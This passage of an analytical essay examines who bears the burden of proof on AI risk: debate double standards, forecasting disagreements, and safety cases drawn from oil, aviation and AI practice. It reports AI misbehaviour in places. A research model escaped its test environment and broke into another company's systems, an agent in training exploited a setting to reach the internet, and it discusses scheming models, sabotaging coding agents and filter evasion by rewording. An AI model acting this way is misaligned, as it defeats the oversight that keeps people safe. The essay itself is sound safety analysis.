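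Their stronger point is that companies control much of the evidence. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could help someone sue. If regulators can't act without evidence and companies needn't produce any, companies gain by keeping quiet.

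Casper and colleagues distinguish rules about what developers may do with AI from procedural rules, such as requirements to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to postpone restrictions on what developers may do, but they say it is a reason to adopt procedural rules, because those rules produce knowledge. In Solum's terms, the developer would carry the burden of production, while a government that wanted to restrict a model would still carry the burden of persuasion.

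Critics fear that such rules would lead to tougher ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers. They also call the cost of registration practically negligible. That is plausible for filing a form, but less so for a full outside risk assessment. Large developers have already promised to do some of this work, however.

### A ban as the default

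The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would far surpass people at almost every mental task until scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in" (printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A commenter on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) cited a poll in which 64 percent of people thought superhuman AI should wait for proof and 5 percent supported fast, unregulated development.

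The statement makes prohibition the default and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence. The standard of proof is less clear. A broad consensus needn't be unanimous, and scientists could agree that a project was safe while accepting a small remaining risk. The text doesn't specify how small that risk must be or who would decide that a consensus existed. Public buy-in is a matter of consent, so the prohibition could remain even if a developer had perfect evidence of safety.

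The ban would not cover AI tools in general, which the Future of Life Institute says could help people flourish. This brings the proposal closer to meeting Gardiner's condition that a precaution should give up little, though people who expect superintelligence to cure most diseases would say it gives up the largest gains. To meet Steel's consistency requirement, supporters would also have to consider whether a ban could itself lead to a catastrophe, for example by leaving superintelligence to a secret project with no safety staff. They would have to judge that danger by the same standard of evidence.

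The argument from irreversibility supports the statement, because governments could lift the ban later. Scientists would first have to learn enough from weaker systems to agree that superintelligence could be built safely.

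## Double standards on both sides of the AI risk debate

People who argue about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe often accuse each other of having no evidence, even when their own view has no better support. This is an "isolated demand for rigor", a phrase from Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014) for a strict standard that someone applies only to claims they want to reject. Alexander illustrates it by recasting the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle thief in the Old West. When a rancher catches him, Heraclitus argues that nothing stays the same over time, so this can't be the cow the rancher bought. But he doesn't apply that argument to the proceeds he puts in a bank, which he expects to get back.

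Alexander also imagines a "Science Czar" who rules on whether the minimum wage helps the economy. Economists bring him a favorable study, and he asks for stronger statistics. Five years later they return with stronger statistics, and he objects that the new study shows only a correlation. They run a ten-year randomized trial across whole countries, and he worries that other teams ran trials and never published them. Each objection is sound, but he then declares the question settled when a study of six restaurants in Ohio finds a slight, statistically insignificant sign of harm.

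A reader can test for an isolated demand by applying the same standard to something the speaker already believes. Alexander does not fault the statistician Cosma Shalizi for doubting the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as strict about everything else. A speaker can still justify a stricter standard for one claim if it was initially less probable or if wrongly accepting it would do more harm, but he should say which reason he is relying on.

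If one side fails the test, that doesn't make the other side right. The czar's objections would be just as sound if he were a hypocrite, but to be consistent he has to either discount the Ohio study too or give the earlier studies some credit.

### Demands for testable evidence

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay in which he told people to stop "freaking out", as Guzman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*. Andreessen asked people who fear that AI will kill everyone what their testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. These are good questions, but he didn't apply them to his own predictions, such as that every child will have an infinitely patient AI tutor. A defender could reply that a school can try out a tutor before a whole country adopts it, and that earlier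 technologies have usually made people better off. That is a good answer for tutors but a weaker one for the claim that AI will save the world, which depends on future systems just as the warnings do.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett and colleagues, 2025) criticizes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superhuman AI. Barnett and colleagues say that a book with that title should be full of evidence and isn't. But Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and nobody has seen an AI that can do all work, either. Their best reply would be that automation happens in steps, so anyone can check each year which jobs AI has learned to do, while the book's prediction offers few such checks before the disaster. A commenter on the forum copy of the piece objected that insisting that only empirical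 evidence counts is also a fault.

*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the same book in the libertarian magazine Reason, calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. That rule is fair for claims that start out improbable. But it would also be extraordinary for people to control machines indefinitely when those machines outthink them at everything, and a skeptic who believes they will should explain why that claim needs less evidence.

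*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a forum post from January 2026, makes the most detailed complaint. Its author, who reviews papers for computer science conferences, wants policy to rest on high-quality studies that other studies have corroborated. The author finds three substitutes for such studies in arguments that very powerful AI is near. The first is a story whose ending feels inevitable. The second is a homemade forecasting model, which the author compares to the budgets for railway projects in their city, where supporters and opponents each adjust the passenger numbers until the total suits them. The third is evidence for one claim presented as evidence for another, such as treating progress on short programming tasks as a sign of progress in every kind of work.

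Commenters applied the post's demand for academic consensus to the post itself. One pointed out that it dismissed a well-known forecasting model by linking to two blog posts. Another asked what evidence supports peer review, given how many published results have failed to replicate. The author answered that peer review only removes the worst papers, and that the real test is whether other researchers criticize a result or build on it. That standard is reasonable, but the post also calls creating a "god-like AI" impossible and cites no study for that claim.

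The second commenter also argued that doing nothing is a decision, so someone who lacks good evidence still has to choose. The author replied that charities can spend the money on causes with proven benefits instead. This argument is stronger for donations than for regulation. Even for donations, as the commenter answered, rigorous evidence that one cause does good doesn't rigorously show that it does more good than another.

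### Stories and predictions of catastrophe

The scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes month by month how AI might progress to superhuman ability and escape human control. Each added detail makes such a story more vivid but less likely to come true as a whole. Readers who find the scenario convincing can test their standards by imagining an equally detailed story in which AI cures most diseases and never causes a disaster. If they would dismiss that story as fiction, they shouldn't count the plot of *AI 2027* as evidence.

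Defenders of *AI 2027* can reply that it also made testable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that progress on its quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July. For example, they had predicted a score of 85 percent on a programming test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they predicted. They also acknowledged an error in a graph they had published. This respectable record answers the charge that *AI 2027* is just a story, but it covers the early part of the scenario, before the AI systems turn against people.

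Nobody can directly test the central claim of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* until someone builds a superhuman AI. The same is true of the claim that such an AI would be safe, so calling the book unfalsifiable doesn't favor the optimists. The lack of a direct test does count against being very confident in either claim, and the book's title states its claim without qualification. A defender could say that we can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps, as when we predict that an amateur will lose to a chess champion. But we have records of thousands of games between weak and strong players, and none of a contest between people and a superhuman AI.

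Today's models provide indirect evidence about the book's argument. Anyone who counts a deceptive model as support for it has to count an honest one at least slightly against it, and a skeptic who finds honest models reassuring should find deceptive ones worrying.

### What each side says about the other's motives

Andreessen questioned his opponents' motives, which he said he normally wouldn't do. He said that some of them are paid to predict doom, and he compared their movement to a cult. Critics question his motives too. The blog Disconnect described his firm as one of the biggest boosters of cryptocurrency and described his essay as a new story to fill the gap after the crypto market collapsed.

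Other suspected motives are less about money. Someone who has warned of disaster for years may want to be proved right and may fear losing friends by changing sides. An engineer may want to believe that her career has done some good. Some people fear any big change, while others find the thought of extinction so frightening that they look for reasons to dismiss it. Many people who warn about AI are technology enthusiasts who would love to hear that it is safe, because they hope it will cure diseases and postpone death.

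A forum essay by a former neuroscience researcher who now works on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) argues that motivated reasoning affects everyone in the field. Experiments usually find modest biases, but these can compound because a view about AI risk depends on many judgments. People choose how to frame the question, which evidence to read, how to rate its quality and what to remember, and they trust colleagues who have made the same choices. If eight such judgments each raised the odds of a conclusion by 10 percent, the odds would more than double (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), and someone who should have put the probability at 50 percent would put it at about 68 percent. The essay's own estimates, which its author calls very rough, work in a similar way. Biases in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

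The essay illustrates framing with two analyses from 2022. Joe Carlsmith listed six conditions that would all have to hold for power-seeking AI to cause a catastrophe. He multiplied their probabilities and got about 5 percent, which he later raised to 10 percent. Soares listed things that would all have to go right to avoid a catastrophe, and put the chance of one above 90 percent. Either kind of list can mislead. If disaster requires six steps that are each 60 percent likely, its probability is about 5 percent. If safety requires four safeguards that each have a 50 percent chance of working, the probability that at least one fails is about 94 percent. Both calculations assume that the items are independent, and either list could be incomplete. A skeptic who distrusts long chains of reasoning about doom should apply the same standard to arguments for safety.

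A person's motive doesn't refute what they claim. Andreessen would profit from an AI boom whether or not AI was dangerous, and a safety researcher would want funding in either case. An argument's quality doesn't depend on who makes it, and readers can check it for themselves, though they may still need to ask what evidence it omits.

Testimony is different, because the listener has to rely on the speaker's judgment. Suppose 10 percent of models are dangerous, and an employee who wants to keep her job calls 99 percent of safe models safe, but also 80 percent of dangerous ones. If she says a model is safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 10 to about 8 percent. If she says it is dangerous, the chance rises to about 69 percent, because she almost never says that about a safe model. We should therefore give testimony more weight when it goes against the speaker's interests than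 when it serves them.

Nobody knows these percentages, and it is easy to invent a motive for anyone. Someone who discounts company employees because of their salaries should also discount campaigners whose salaries depend on public alarm.

### An eight-week argument between forecasters

If misunderstanding or lack of effort caused the disagreement, a long and careful discussion ought to reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, published in March 2024, describes one such discussion. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical of the danger. The worried participants were specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, the charitable funder that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism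 movement. Two of the skeptics were specialists, and nine were superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events.

For eight weeks in April and May 2023, skeptics and worried participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. They read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31.

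| Median forecast | Skeptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

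The two groups hardly converged, and the arguments don't fully explain the change that did occur. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap well.

Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. Participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would have narrowed the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

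The groups disagreed more about the longer term, including when AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many large animals died out after people arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the skeptics wanted demonstrations.

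These differences could produce very different probabilities without any double standard. To test whether the skeptics' distrust of theory was an isolated demand, researchers would have to check whether the skeptics distrusted theory equally on other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute lists this as a question for future work, along with whether people who trust such theories forecast better or worse. It also mentions motivated reasoning as a possible reason the groups didn't converge, but the project wasn't designed to detect it. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. That could reflect group loyalty, or a sensible belief that their peers would do so only for good reasons.

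Such projects fairly often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in one said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said nobody's had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

People can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. One skeptic called a 1 percent risk high. Another thought the policy should be the same whether the chance of 60 percent of humanity dying was 1 percent or 25 percent. Both groups' final estimates would exceed a decision threshold of 0.1 percent, the stricter of the earlier examples.

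### What the record of capability forecasts shows

Most of the institute's questions won't have answers until 2030, but many earlier predictions about AI capabilities can already be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scores 18 months of these predictions and finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took six to 18 months.

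Todd's forecasts were more ambitious than most, but he still underestimated AI progress on some questions. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. When the former Google chief Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

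Todd argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has a motive to find that progress was fast. But readers can check his figures, and he includes some that don't help his case. He may have overestimated AI companies' revenue, and he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

Forecasters did better on some shorter-term predictions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62 percent and the best model scored 82 percent. So the errors Todd found don't mean that every forecast of AI progress is too low.

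Progress that beats expectations counts against anyone who says confidently that AI won't be able to do something soon. It is also relevant to the adversarial collaboration, because most of its skeptics were superforecasters and they expected AI to displace people about 400 years later than the worried group did. Such progress is a reason to move their date closer, but it is much weaker evidence about what goals an advanced AI would have or whether anyone could control it.

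Suppose two people both think there is a 40 percent chance of superhuman AI by 2050. One thinks such an AI would have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the other thinks 50 percent, so they put the overall risk of catastrophe at 0.4 and 20 percent. If rapid progress leads both of them to double the chance of superhuman AI to 80 percent, their risk estimates rise to 0.8 and 40 percent. Both now see more danger, but the gap between their estimates has doubled from 19.6 to 39.2 percentage points.

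Forecasters can improve at predicting test scores because they soon find out how accurate they were, but they can't get that feedback on predictions of human extinction. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, compares the problem to rolling a die with some sides hidden. If one side has a star, two don't, and the other three are hidden, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, and Todd's results don't show what is on the hidden sides.

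## How a safety case places the burden on the developer

A company with a finished AI model has to decide whether to release it, even if forecasters still disagree about AI. If it uses a safety case, the company has to write down why it thinks the model is safe enough, in enough detail for someone else to find the weak points. In Solum's terms, the company carries both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion. But the people who write the safety case are trying to show that the model is safe, which gives them a reason to overlook signs that it isn't.

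### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a top claim and a context, which limits where and for how long the claim applies. The developer breaks the top claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The developer also needs an argument for why the evidence supports the smaller claims, and why these together support the top claim.

The invented company whose model solved none of 40 hacking puzzles might write this:

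- Top claim: there is less than a 4 percent chance that selling the model to everyone would lead to serious break-ins.
- Context: customers use the model through the company's website and can't download it. The claim expires after six months, or sooner if the model changes.
- Inability claim: the model can't break into an office network. Evidence: it solved none of the 40 puzzles.
- Filter claim: a filter blocks requests for help with a break-in. Evidence: it stopped 196 of 200 test requests.
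- Monitoring claim: if a customer gets past the filter, staff will cut off access before the customer does much damage. Evidence: they took 20 minutes in a drill.

The argument for the inability claim is that breaking into a network takes the skills the puzzles test. The argument for the top claim is that either the model lacks the ability, or the filter and staff together keep the risk low. The company could therefore still have a case if the inability claim failed, though a weaker one.

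Engineers often draw the whole structure as a diagram. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such format, Goal Structuring Notation. They complain that people writing about AI sometimes leave out the argument. In one published example, test evidence sits directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no explanation of how the evidence supports the claim. In the invented case, the same omission would hide a doubtful assumption. The model got into the practice network three times using a password from a readable file, which takes no skill at puzzles, and real offices also leave passwords where others can find them.

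### Piper Alpha and "as low as reasonably practicable"

Britain's nuclear industry had used safety cases since the 1960s, but the best-known example followed an oil disaster. On July 6, 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990 that government inspections had been too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case showing that it had identified the major hazards and controlled them.

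Under regulations issued in 1992, an operator needed the regulator to accept its safety case before it could run a platform. This put the burden of proof on the operator and made "no operation" the default. It also shifted the job of identifying hazards from the rule-writers to the operator. When inspectors check a platform against a list of rules, an operator can comply with every rule and still have a hazard that none of them covers.

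British employers generally have to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". The courts explained this test in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which concerned a miner who died when part of an underground road collapsed. An employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a precaution costs $3 million and would prevent $1 million of harm on average. It would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. But if "grossly disproportionate" meant ten times as much, the employer would have to take the precaution unless it cost more than $10 million. The law sets no fixed multiple, but it treats a missing precaution as a worse mistake than an unnecessary one. This asymmetry is defensible because it openly reflects the harm each mistake does.

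A risk can be as low as is practicable and still be too high, so British regulators also use upper limits. They would not normally let an activity continue if, for example, it exposed a worker to more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year.

Feakins and colleagues suggest applying a British test to AI, under which the person responsible may accept a remaining risk once the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to it. They also note that even a tiny chance of human extinction seems to make the risk infinite. If the harm really were infinite, no precaution could be grossly disproportionate to it. Someone would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe, and people who disagree about AI risk would disagree about that value too.

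### The Nimrod

A safety case can follow the prescribed form and still miss the danger. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe, a hazard that came from design decisions made decades earlier. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod that should have identified this hazard.

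The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved the work without reading BAE's reports.

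Thirty years of flying was some evidence that the plane was safe, but the purpose of the exercise was to look for dangers that such a record could not reveal. The team's confidence in the plane made the search seem unnecessary.

The planes were also already in service, and by default they stayed there while the paperwork was incomplete. If the ministry had really placed the burden of proof on the people who wanted to keep flying, so many unresolved hazards would have counted against them. An AI company is in a similar position if it writes a safety case for a model that its own staff already use every day.

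### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, drew a general criticism of safety cases from failures like this in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice supporting evidence and miss contrary evidence. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. In hazard analysis, for example, they start from an accident and work backward to everything that could cause it.

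The psychological evidence partly supports her, since Dawson's students tested a claim better when they wanted to reject it. Kunda's point that people look to justify what they already want to believe is, if anything, more worrying, because a safety case is such a justification. Requiring one may therefore do little to restrain a team that wants to release its model. Lawyers also argue for a conclusion chosen in advance, but in court another lawyer argues against them.

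Advocates of safety cases have several replies. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as the last step of a risk assessment that begins by identifying hazards, much as Leveson recommends. Engineers log every hazard and what they did to remove it or make it less likely. A company that skips this work and writes only the final argument produces what critics within the field call "paper safety". Advocates can also point out that lists of rules invite box-ticking too, and that Haddon-Cave himself wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. A written argument also gives outsiders something specific to challenge.

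These replies show that a good safety case is possible, but not what would make a company with a deadline write one. A hazard log depends on the same company's willingness to add to it. Leveson's objection therefore seems right about safety cases that only one side has worked on, and weaker where someone with the opposite aim has examined the argument.

There is little evidence from practice about how well safety cases work. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for a NASA report, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). ("Assurance case" is the broader term, covering properties such as security as well as safety.) They identified seven claimed benefits and gave evidence for and against each. Interviews and published accounts can help explain how safety cases might help, but they can't show how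 many accidents safety cases prevent. Comparing North Sea accident rates before and after 1992 can't easily show this either, because safety cases were introduced alongside other changes among Cullen's 106 recommendations, including changes to the regulator, maintenance permits and emergency equipment.

Attempts to measure the strength of an argument have also gone badly. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, both at NASA, examined 12 proposed ways of calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves. For each method, they found cases where it gave implausible answers. A release board should therefore be suspicious if a company reports 97.3 percent confidence in its safety case.

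### Looking for reasons to doubt

Some engineers have tried to build Leveson's attitude into the safety case itself by asking its writers to record defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to the claim. In eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, confidence comes from removing these doubts one by one. More evidence of the same kind increases confidence only if it removes another doubt.

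A defeater can attack the evidence, the reasoning or the claim itself. The invented company's inability claim faces all three kinds:

- The zero on the puzzles may come from a crashed tool.
- The model may be able to break into a network without the skills that the puzzles test.
- The model did break into the practice network, on 9 of 40 attempts.

The doubt about the tool is the only one that nobody at the company raised. To address it, an engineer reads the logs and finds that the tool crashed on 12 of the 40 puzzles. Those 12 results are not evidence about the model's ability, so only 28 failures count. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the model's success rate rises from about 7 percent to about 10 percent. The engineer then repairs the tool and reruns the 12 puzzles, and the model solves three.

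The doubt removes the evidence for the inability claim, so the company has to withdraw the claim. The top claim now depends entirely on the filter and the staff, so the team has to examine both more closely. The filter missed 4 of its 200 test requests, or 2 percent, but a customer can keep rewording a request. If each attempt has an independent 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts gets through is 64 percent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). The team could lock an account after five refusals, which would reduce the chance to about 10 percent. But an attacker can open more accounts, so the team has to add that doubt to its list.

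Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts removed out of the number identified. This isn't an ordinary probability, and they don't treat it as one. A team that lists three doubts and removes them all gets a perfect score, while a team that lists 20 and removes 18 scores lower, even though its list may come from a more careful search. A company that rewards high scores therefore discourages people from looking for doubts. The score also doesn't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

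Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2021, is a stricter version of the same idea. Reviewers examine the argument for the claim, the doubts about it, and how those doubts were handled, then judge how much risk the remaining doubts leave. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that those making the case have looked hard enough to be sure that no realistic new information would overturn the decision.

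Bloomfield and Rushby also want authors to weigh how well the evidence fits a counterclaim as well as the claim, which amounts to asking for a likelihood ratio. If the tool crashes every time, a capable model and an incapable one are equally likely to score zero, so the ratio is 1 and the score supports neither claim. An author who considers only the inability claim may think the zero fits it perfectly and miss that it fits the opposite claim just as well.

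### How AI researchers adapted the idea

Clymer and colleagues' *Safety Cases* (March 2024), which influenced much of the later work on safety cases for AI, sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four types. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even though it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, published that October, predicted that developers would rely on inability at first and turn to safeguards or good behavior as models became more dangerous. The invented company made the same change when it could no longer claim inability. Each later type of argument is harder to make, because a test can show fairly directly that a model fails at a task but not that it will always choose to behave.

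Feakins and colleagues use aviation to illustrate their complaint about the focus on release. An airliner is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and its not crashing in tests is only one part of the argument that it is safe. Similarly, a developer worried about biological weapons could describe both its test results and what it removed from the training data.

Clymer and colleagues limited their framework to catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues also ask whether a system that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches that level, and who decides. This matters for the burden of proof because a developer has to prove only what the top claim covers, which leaves out any harm that a narrow definition excludes.

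One example safety case has the top goal that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". It covers two dangers: a model that hides bad goals, and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, the developer has to give evidence about controls during development, at release and afterward. This is more thorough than a set of final tests. But the goal doesn't specify how small the chance of a catastrophe must be, so the example shows where evidence is needed without setting a standard of proof.

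They are more explicit about who should be accountable for the remaining risk. They mention a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to reduce scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. In other industries, a named "risk owner" would have to accept the risk that is left or pay to reduce it further.

Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they criticize Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. They say that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected them. That is a reason to keep safety cases, but it has little bearing on whether a second document, written by people trying to prove danger, would help correct the bias in the safety case.

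Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic complaint, which Feakins and colleagues describe as the view that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This is a fair description of the ideal, but Greenblatt is worried about how companies under pressure will use the format.

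### A trial with a robot maker

A reviewer can also accept a safety case without understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, from August 2026, warns that this is becoming more likely as companies make decisions faster and use AI to write safety cases. A well-written case used to be good evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, but an AI can now produce a coherent one that no person has thought through.

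The paper proposes that the decision-maker write a short safety case about their own understanding. They would have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. Finally, they would have to identify the argument's simplifications and show that each is accurate enough for the decision.

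To try the method, the researchers invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to use an AI agent to write code for its products, but the agent might secretly sabotage them. The researchers used Google DeepMind's published safety case about scheming as part of RobotCorp's own, as a carmaker might rely on a supplier's safety case for the brakes.

Because RobotCorp didn't have Google's oversight, the researchers had to replace that part of the argument with one about checking the agent's code. They also considered three doubts about timing: staff may take too long to respond after they detect a problem, the agent may become more capable while the claim is still in force, and bad code may already be running in robots that customers have bought. The last is a problem for any argument that relies on shutting the agent down.

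According to the paper, frontier developers don't currently supply customers with such component cases. So a customer may have to show that its product is safe without access to evidence that only the developer has.

The trial shows that people can apply the method, and that applying it changed the system as well as the document. It doesn't show that the method leads to better decisions, because the company was fictional, the researchers played the roles, and nobody took the tests of understanding they devised. Bloomfield, one of the researchers, helped create both Assurance 2.0 and the new method, so the paper, like a developer's safety case, is an argument for a conclusion that some of its authors would like to be true.

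### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI began to apply safety cases to training in 2026, after a research model escaped from its test environment in July and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company now prepares "explicit safety cases" before training runs it expects to increase a model's abilities significantly, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman*. He said earlier safety policies had focused on the release of finished models. Preparing safety cases before training partly answers the complaint that they start too late.

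Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines that called for structured safety documents before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because AI models are harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training, another member of the team looks for flaws in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The people running the training have to answer it. The case then goes to the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The company should also have a plan for immediately pausing every run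 that depends on the case if a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate it. OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it published the guidelines.

Separate vetoes deliberately make it easier to stop a run than to continue it. Suppose each of the three executives has a 50 percent chance of noticing a fatal flaw and a 10 percent chance of wrongly vetoing a safe run. If they judge independently, at least one will stop a dangerous run 87.5 percent of the time, but they will also stop about 27 percent of safe runs. This tradeoff is worthwhile if clearing a dangerous run is much worse than stopping a safe one. The benefit shrinks if all three rely on the same summary.

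On September 20, an agent in training exploited a faulty setting to send questions to a chatbot on the internet, which its environment should have prevented. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added two independent barriers. These details come from 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese newspaper's summary of *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on November 18. The incident disproved a claim that the environment was sealed, and OpenAI acted before anyone had shown that the leak did serious harm.

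The November document extends review to the whole life of a model. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release to the public. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model, so the burden is on whoever wants to proceed. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice.

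Most of these reviewers work for the company whose case they review, and so does whoever writes the dissent report. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their sudden dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's safety cases program. The letter gives only their side, and they deny leaking information to the press or exceeding their roles in dealing with outside groups. But even if OpenAI had good reasons to fire them, an employee who isn't sure what the company will tolerate may write a milder dissent report, and executives could mistake that caution for a lack of serious concerns.

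## Company reports that dangerous capabilities are absent or contained

The invented company says its model can't break into an office network. This is a rule-out claim, a developer's claim that its model lacks a given dangerous capability or tendency. Such claims save the developer work. For example, if a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, the developer doesn't have to show that a filter would stop it from helping.

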